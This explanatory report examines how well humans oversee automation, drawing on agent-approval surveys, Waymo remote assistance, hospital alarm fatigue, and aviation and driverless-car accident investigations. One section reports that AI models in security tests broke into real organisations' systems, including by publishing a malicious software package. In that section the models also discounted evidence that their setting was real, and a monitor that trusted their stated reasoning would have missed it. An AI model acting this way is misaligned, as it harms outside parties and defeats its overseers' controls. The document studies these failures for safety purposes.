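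Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% reported often approving something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Most of that gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more unchecked approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action. People who pay attention to incidents may also notice their own lapses more and be readier to admit them, so these results don't show that awareness makes people careless.

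Supervising agents was tiring, even though 83% of the developers said agents had reduced their workload. About 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. The hardest tasks were understanding code they had not written and keeping track of changes across files and sessions. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and supervision demands this high, so some may have traded a lot of routine work for a smaller amount of difficult checking.

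A survey is a reasonable way to learn whether people find their work exhausting, but it cannot measure a detection rate, because people cannot report errors they never noticed. The programmers who missed hidden defects in the experiment described earlier were confident in their code 79% of the time. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had sped them up when they had in fact taken 19% longer. Terms such as "often" and "close review" also mean different things to different people. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from social media and a paid survey site, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because they were completed implausibly fast.

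Employers could check such answers against their records, but only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests occasionally sending reviewers a wrong proposal that the system will block before it does damage. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows.

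### Remote workers for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has largely eliminated the job of monitoring its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. These workers answer questions rather than monitor the cars. A car sends them a question when its software is uncertain what to do, and it can reject their advice.

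The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some remote staff can, in rare cases, move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that Waymo told Congress this had happened only in training.

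Answering questions avoids the vigilance decrement, because a worker who receives a question knows there is something to look at. But the worker can help only if the car detects the problem and the worker answers correctly. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

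The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, asks whether a slow connection had given the worker outdated information. That seems unlikely, since the bus was standing still and messages between Waymo's cars and its American centres typically take 0.15 seconds. Whatever the reason, the car had stopped correctly, and the worker's answer led it to drive on.

One worker for 43 cars would be a very high fan-out if every car needed regular attention, as that measure assumes. But the workload here depends on how often the cars request help. Markey's office asked seven companies how often that happens, and none would answer. As a rough guide, if each request took 30 seconds and the workers were busy 70% of the time, 70 workers could handle about two requests an hour from each of 3,000 cars. Presumably fewer cars are on the road at once, which would leave more time for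 each.

Such averages are no use when all the cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

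SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation.

If 1,500 cars had stopped at once and each had needed a minute from one of 70 workers, the last would have waited about 21 minutes. The real delays could have been longer, because some robotaxis were blocking others. According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, someone may have to free particular cars before the rest can move, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also means people will check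 fewer of the cars' decisions.

### Waymo's crash record and its freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that the department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May. Another car had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

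Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, describes Waymo's own analysis, which found 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found a much lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers: 1.28 crashes per million miles versus 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

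A low crash rate doesn't contradict the regulator's decision. A car that enters a construction closure without hitting anyone endangers the road workers but isn't counted as an injury crash. Rare conditions also hardly affect an average. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers on one mile in 1,000 and kept their 82% advantage on the rest, the overall reduction would still be 81%.

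The restriction in effect narrowed the cars' operating conditions, the circumstances in which a machine has been shown to work. Remote workers could have helped only if the cars had detected the closures and requested guidance. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with trained specialists. If the specialists sit in the car and watch it drive, they will have much the same job as the operator in Tempe.

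### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital monitors check patients' readings automatically and sound an alarm to alert a nurse when one appears abnormal. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they examined, 89% were false.

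Alarm fatigue means responding more slowly or less often after many alarms that needed no action. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. Nurses responded more slowly when their patients' monitors had produced more of these alarms over the previous two hours. On the ordinary ward, 99% of alarms needed no action, so responding slowly may have been a sensible use of time as well as a sign of fatigue, but it is still dangerous for a patient whose alarm does need action.

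In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received from a computer system. The likelihood that clinicians accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit, and it was also lower when more of the reminders were repeats. The amount of work they had made no detectable difference. They also did not accept fewer alerts of a new kind as the months passed, as would be expected if they had simply become numb to alerts. Removing repeated and uninformative alerts might therefore help more than a break would. The same could be true of an agent's permission requests, though clinicians and programmers may differ.

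### Endoscopists who began using AI

Working with a machine may affect how well people do the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this effect in 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it.

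The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

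Nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma, so these percentages don't measure how often the doctors found one that was present. If fewer of the later patients had one, the figure would have fallen without any change in the doctors' performance. The study also did not compare these centres with others that went without AI over the same winter. Venet Osmani, a researcher in medical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed.

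When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before, even though trials have generally found that such systems raise the rate. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it suggests that something besides the doctors' skill may have changed, which is another reason for caution.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but searched less thoroughly because they had become used to the marks on the screen. If so, a reminder might be enough to restore their performance, whereas a loss of skill would need practice. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by testing doctors on recordings with known adenomas before and after they start using AI.

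### Whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who supervise AI agents. They add that an agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than anyone can follow, so people fall back on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent summary.

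Mitchell and her colleagues think the damage could spread to the agent, because developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, simplified summaries, which will make later errors harder to catch.

The records support part of this argument. Developers approve many actions without a close look, and nurses slow down after a run of useless alarms. But both could be changes in attention or effort, which people can recover. Mackworth's participants returned to their initial performance after half an hour's rest. To show that the ability itself erodes, researchers would need to find people getting worse at the work, and the endoscopy study is the closest evidence. Even if its result is right, those doctors used AI as an aid while doing the examination themselves, which is different from supervising an agent that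 does the work.

Other evidence suggests that supervising agents does not quickly make people passive. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than new ones, and Baumann and colleagues found that the interruption rate in their sessions stayed stable over time. These findings don't refute Mitchell and her colleagues, though, because neither includes a count of the errors that users missed.

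One objection to their argument is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show whether people will manage it. These records also can't test the claim about training, which would require comparing agents trained on tired users' approvals with agents trained on alert users' approvals.

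Their proposed remedies include having overseers regularly do the work without AI, rotating them between tasks, and planting known errors in the agent's output. An overseer who misses a planted error could be given a break or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results against people.

Planted errors could also test whether people who supervise agents lose their ability to detect errors. Every few months, a company could give the same planted errors to people who supervise agents all day and to colleagues who still do the work by hand. If only the supervisors' detection rate fell, and a week's rest did not restore it, that would be good evidence of lost ability. The company would have to assign people to the two groups at random, since those who choose to supervise agents may differ from the start. It would also have to keep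 the scores out of performance reviews, or people would spend their time hunting for the planted errors.

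## Accident investigations

Researchers can plant errors to measure how often people miss a failure. An accident investigation covers only one failure, but in far more detail, because investigators can recover video, software logs and flight data that show what happened second by second. They can also obtain the manufacturer's safety analysis and training records, and then compare the job that designers gave a person with the evidence that anyone could do it.

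### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor caused Boeing's MCAS program to push the nose down repeatedly, and the design relied on the pilots to counter it.

MCAS moves the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure, which includes turning off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and trimming the aircraft by hand. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they agreed with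 the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. It made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault, so the test left out the airspeed and altitude warnings, and the stall warning that shakes the control column, all of which occurred on the real flights. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time, so it classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That classification determined how much protection the design needed.

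Three crews encountered the fault, and each responded differently. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the accident. They countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight and landed.

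The next Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew should have been better prepared, because after the Lion Air crash the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

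Even the crew that landed safely did not respond as quickly as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. The three flights are good evidence that the assumption was wrong, but they don't show how much of the delay the extra alerts caused. The NTSB was also working from preliminary accident reports. A simulator experiment could measure the alerts' effect by giving some crews only the stabiliser movement and others the full set of alerts.

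### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

Uber told its operators to watch the road and the software, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Uber relied on the operators most where its software was weakest. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber knew that they did, since it trained operators to look out for them.

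The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. According to the NTSB, it classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each change it had no record of which way she was moving. It did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had designed in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, but only 0.2 seconds before impact.

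The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when Uber's software began suppressing braking for one second. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to act, full braking from that point would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 14 mph. However, the software could not have braked that hard even without the delay, because Uber had also limited how strongly and how suddenly it could brake.

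The Volvo that Uber modified came with its own emergency braking. Uber turned this off during automated driving because its radar could interfere with the radar in Uber's system, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the car also either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down significantly.

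With these protections gone or weakened, safety depended more on the operator, who now worked alone. Until about five months before the crash, each test car carried a second person, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber removed that person after deciding that a new tablet made the task simple enough for the driver, and this allowed it to run more cars. Watching for hazards had not been the second person's main job, but the NTSB considered that a second person might notice a hazard the driver missed and would remind the driver of her duties.

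Uber also had evidence that operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its infrequent checks of video from inside the cars identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, when an alert warned her that the software was disengaging, she took control within about three seconds. That is only one response, but it suggests that she could still react to alerts while the show was playing, even though she did not keep looking for hazards without them.

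The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. That left little time to spare, since the average takeover time in experiments was just under three seconds. However, a driver already watching the road with a foot over the brake would probably have been faster than average.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots then had to fly using speed displays that depended on the same probes, so this was a common-cause failure.

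The pilots still had some reliable information, including the engine thrust and the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose above or below the horizon. Airbus and Air France had a procedure for this situation, in which pilots set pitch and thrust to known values instead of relying on the speed. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes a simulation of the first 50 seconds or so. If the pilots had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

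Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. A sustained stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft soon stalled. It hit the sea about three and a half minutes later, killing everyone on board.

The pilots had been trained for faulty speed readings and for stalls, but in conditions unlike those of the accident flight. They had practised the emergency response to faulty speed readings at low altitude, and a recent training session included none of the failure messages that appeared on the accident flight. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where they had a larger margin before a stall, and they had known the stall was coming. They had little practice flying by hand at cruising altitude. The BEA thought any crew would have been surprised when the autopilot disconnected.

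The flight computers had detected a sudden drop in several speed readings, using a check designed to identify blocked probes. But the cockpit display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and not the speed failure itself. The other co-pilot spent time reading these messages while the aircraft climbed. He also switched his colleague's display to another source of speed data just before the original recovered, which prolonged the false reading.

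Other cues may have made the situation harder to understand. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and reappeared several times and sometimes indicated that the nose should go up.

The stall warning then became misleading. Once the aircraft was deep in the stall, the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data the warning needed, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. Lowering the nose was correct, but it seemed to cause the warning, and raising the nose seemed to stop it. At least twice, the pilot apparently responded to the warning by raising the nose.

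Bad data explains only part of what the pilot did. The BEA could fairly easily understand his first abrupt movement as a reaction to surprise, but had more trouble explaining why he kept pulling the nose up. It considered stress, turbulence, fear of flying too fast and the influence of the flight director, but could not establish which mattered most.

### AI models that entered real systems

In a more recent case, people made the first mistake and the machine failed to correct it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of the models' behaviour and reported a fourth incident.

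Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the tests, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released products. Isolation from the internet was therefore an important protection, and when it failed, the models' own judgement was one of the few left. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work without human intervention. Anthropic found the incidents only by searching its records afterwards, and it did not find one from January until August.

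In the most serious incident, a model published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, meaning that the faulty setup was mainly to blame.

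After further tests, Anthropic changed its view and now describes the model's behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It showed separate copies of the model individual results from the run without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Researchers also reran the model with clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

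"Mistaken context" is therefore only a partial explanation. The people running the test were wrong about its setting, but the model received evidence of their mistake and discounted it. Another model recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third stopped when it realised it was attacking real systems, but continued in most reruns.

A second check can repeat the mistake of the system it monitors. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the setting was simulated. Its newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. These findings come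 from Anthropic's own account, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### What the four failures have in common

The backup had very different amounts of time to act in each case:

| Case | Main failure mode | Warning to the people involved | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX (Lion Air) | Untested assumption about pilots | Several alerts at once | About 8 minutes of repeated nose-down movements |
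| Uber, Tempe | Underload | None until 0.2 seconds before impact | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver |
| Air France 447 | Common-cause failure | Many messages, none naming the speed failure | 46 seconds before the lasting stall warning |
| AI security tests | Mistaken context | None before Anthropic searched its records | 10 to 34 hours of work per run |

More time did not ensure a better response. The Lion Air crew had minutes to respond, but they were also controlling the aircraft and handling other warnings. The people running the AI tests had hours, but did not know anything was wrong.

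An earlier alert might have helped the operator in Tempe, but the pilots needed fewer or clearer alerts. A designer who learned only from Tempe might add alarms to a cockpit that already has too many.

Some cases fit more than one category. The 737 MAX accidents were partly common-cause failures, because the same sensor fault both triggered MCAS and distracted the pilots. Air France 447 also involved an untested assumption that pilots at high altitude would connect the cockpit messages with the right procedure.

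### Blame and hindsight

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but readers could easily take this as a ranking of blame. The operator had the last chance to prevent the crash, and video shows what she did wrong, whereas there is no comparable footage of Uber's decision, months earlier, to remove the second person from the car.

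Investigators can check this tendency by asking whether somebody else would have done the same. The BEA used this test for Air France 447. Other crews with faulty speed readings had also failed to use the procedure and had doubted brief stall warnings, so replacing these pilots would probably not have fixed those problems. There was less evidence that another pilot would have kept pulling the nose up.

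A different operator in Tempe might not have watched a television show. The one who did broke a clear rule, and it is fair to hold her responsible. But 18 other operators had also broken the phone policy, which suggests that the job made distraction more likely. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped suppressing its own braking and installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. If the simulation is right, better software could have saved the pedestrian regardless of who was in the driver's seat.

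Investigators can also choose to leave out the operator's conduct. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said its 737 MAX recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. Indonesia and Ethiopia were leading the accident investigations, and the NTSB was examining the American certification process. This kept attention on a process manufacturers were still using, but it also means the recommendations cannot show how much difference better training would have made.

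Hindsight makes some decisions look worse than they were. Before the Air France 447 accident, a crew that doubted a brief stall warning would often have been right, because in turbulence at cruising altitude such warnings can occur without putting the aircraft in danger. The BEA thought that these brief warnings could damage pilots' trust in the stall warning. Knowing that Air France 447 stalled makes a brief warning seem impossible to ignore.

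The same problem affects judgements about Uber's decision to suppress braking. The crash shows the harm the policy did on one occasion but not how many needless emergency stops it prevented. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it ended the policy, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

### How often people rescue the machine

Accident reports also leave out most of the times a person prevented a crash. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode across all its test locations before the fatal crash, but the NTSB's report does not count the crashes that operators prevented. In one listed crash, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If the operator had missed the parked car, the swerve would presumably not have been listed.

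Defenders of human backups can argue that people routinely rescue failing automation and that accident reports give a distorted picture. The best evidence is from the investigation of Air France 447, in which the BEA studied 13 other flights where A330s or similar A340s had faulty speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

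This shows that crews can often take over successfully, though not that they did so in the way the designers intended. None of the 13 crews appears to have applied the procedure for unreliable speed, and four did not identify the problem as unreliable speed. The crews mostly kept the aircraft steady, or descended, until the readings recovered. They flew well, and the disturbances were fairly short.

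Thirteen successes are also too few to establish that the risk is low. Even if the flights were a fair sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. They may not have been, because the BEA could study only events with enough data. It had too little information to include a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM. On that flight, both pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go, and the crew then pushed the nose down sharply when the stall warning sounded. The aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet, so a simple count would treat the flight as another success, but the pilots' first reaction resembled the one on Air France 447.

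A rescue can make the next failure more likely if people treat it as proof that the system works. After the first Lion Air crew landed, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a third warning light. The NTSB's account does not mention him reporting that the aircraft had repeatedly trimmed itself nose-down, the problem that most endangered the next crew.

Something similar happened with the earlier failures of airspeed readings on Airbus aircraft. The BEA found that Air France, Airbus and the authorities considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. They worked on replacing the probes but did not investigate why crews kept failing to use the procedure. They could have seen from the flight data that the pilots were coping without it.

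## Methods for assigning tasks from both sets of failures

Boeing and Uber had reasons for the backup jobs they gave people, but little evidence that anyone could do those jobs in the conditions where the machine would fail. Engineers and psychologists have been looking for better ways to divide work since the 1950s. To see what each method adds, suppose a company wants to run 30 delivery robots on city pavements, with one operator supervising them all by video from an office. The robots travel at 1.5 metres a second, about walking pace. The company has to decide who stops the robots for pedestrians, who judges when to cross a road and who finds a way round roadworks.

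### The Fitts list

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control for the US National Research Council. It contains 11 statements comparing people with the machines of the time, reprinted by de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. In brief:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
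|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Reacting quickly and applying large forces smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Routine, repetitive work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from examples to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
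| Exercising judgement | |

A company that followed the list would have the robots steer, which is routine, and ask the operator to judge when it is safe to cross. That seems sensible for one crossing but is less so for her 200th of the day, or when a parked van blocks the camera.

The rest of the 1951 report was more careful. Fitts and his colleagues warned against assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. They expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some manual skill, and they wanted operators to have active work to keep them alert. Bainbridge made these points famous in 1983. In 1962, Fitts called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading", but designers kept using it. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review that found some version of the list was still the most widely used method.

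### Objections to comparing people with machines

Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the lists but argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines was a mistake. To compare them, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine, and an engineer with a description that exact can usually build a machine to do the work better. Designers who make the comparison therefore tend to remove the person. Jordan considered people and machines complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

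De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities, such as judgement, that nobody can describe mechanically. This reply would have been stronger in 1951, when Fitts and his colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine that reasoned inductively. Machine learning now does a great deal of inductive reasoning, so a designer who relies on the list has fewer and fewer reasons to keep the operator.

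*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reports Thomas Sheridan's compromise, which is to drop the comparison but keep the facts about what people and machines each do well. For the delivery company, this means asking what the robot and the operator can do together. The robot can measure the speed of an approaching car far more precisely than she can, while she can recognise that a police officer is waving traffic through a red light.

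In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that automating one task changes the rest of a person's job, because people have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine. "MABA-MABA" is a nickname for the Fitts list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". A courier on foot notices an icy step because she is about to tread on it. If robots do the walking, the operator has the new task of working out which of 30 small pictures matters. Instead of asking who does what, Dekker and Woods would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

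De Winter and Dodou object that theories of this kind are hard to test and don't tell a designer whether to automate a particular task. The objection is fair, because the delivery company still has to decide who presses the stop button. They defend the list as a description of the main pattern in automation, which is that designers automate whatever machines do better. But that pattern doesn't show that the designers were right to automate those tasks.

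### Scoring the person and the machine separately

Inagaki describes two other common ways to divide work. In leftover allocation, designers automate everything they can and give people what remains, which is how the operators Bainbridge describes ended up with an arbitrary collection of tasks. In economic allocation, designers give each task to whichever is cheaper, the person or the machine. Neither method includes checking whether a person can do the resulting job.

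Harold Price and his colleagues proposed scoring the person and the machine separately for each task. Price set out the approach in a 1985 article, but the matrix had already appeared in work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*. One axis runs from unsatisfactory to excellent human performance, and the other does the same for the machine. The designer places each task on the matrix and then chooses as follows:

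| | Person acceptable | Person unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine acceptable** | Choose the better one if the difference is large. Otherwise decide on cost, workers' preferences or past experience. | Machine |
| **Machine unacceptable** | Person | Redesign the task, or include it only as a last resort |

The bottom right-hand corner is the important addition, because a designer who only compares a person with a machine will always choose one, even when both are bad at the task. Pulliam and colleagues gave the example of piloting an aircraft in the early days of flight. They also noted that some tasks, such as slowly sorting objects by size, are easy for both.

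A single score for each party still doesn't show how performance degrades as conditions change. The robot and the operator might both judge a road crossing well on a clear day and badly in fog, so the company needs to place the task on the matrix once for each condition. Inagaki makes a similar point about people, who may be better than the machine at the start of a shift and worse when tired, so designers have to decide both who does a task and when. The matrix also doesn't show whether the operator would misjudge the same crossings as the robot.

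In *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, Price and Pulliam treat an assignment as a hypothesis to test. Designers first make the obvious assignments, such as giving the machine any task that requires faster reactions than people have. They divide the remaining work as well as they can, then check whether people can physically and mentally handle their share and whether it forms a coherent job that someone would accept. If either check fails, they divide the work again.

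Few designers seem to have worked this way. Price and Pulliam's company studied the histories of then-recent military systems and could not find one whose designers had systematically assigned functions across the whole system, although Defense Department rules required it. Three decades later, Cummings still saw little progress (*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, 2014).

### The data these methods need

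Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the axes of their matrix. Researchers had measured physical skills such as reaching and tracking, but had almost no measurements for thinking tasks such as diagnosis. Earlier methods had failed because they assumed the data would exist. In his 1985 article, Price wrote of the large quantities of human performance data these methods required: "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will." Jamieson and Skraaning quote this as a prediction that has held for decades, and doubt that researchers will ever have the resources to prove it wrong.

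Logs of AI use provide some evidence against that claim. Jamieson and Skraaning's own nuclear experiment needed a full control room and produced results from eight crews. Anthropic was able to test 1,053 people on a dangerous command by changing the text of a request. When work is done through software, a company can very cheaply record every decision and how long it took.

But the logs do not record which errors people missed, so the company has to plant some. If the robot operator meets two planted hazards per shift, she will have met about 150 after four months. If she catches half of them, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 42% to 58%, which is precise enough for planning. Twenty operators together would meet about as many in four days, but the result would be an average, which could hide a poor performer.

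Price's harder requirement was that designers be able to adjust the data to the conditions of a system that did not exist yet. Logs help much less with this, because detection rates differ too much from one setting to another, as they did in the experiments on approving agents' actions. A company can now measure how well its own operators do a task during a trial, but it still cannot look up the answer while it is designing the system. The company may also have to measure again whenever new software changes the errors the robots make.

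### Listing how the machine can fail

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military adopted in the late 1940s, to think through failures before they have data. For each part of a system, they write down how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and how anyone would find out.

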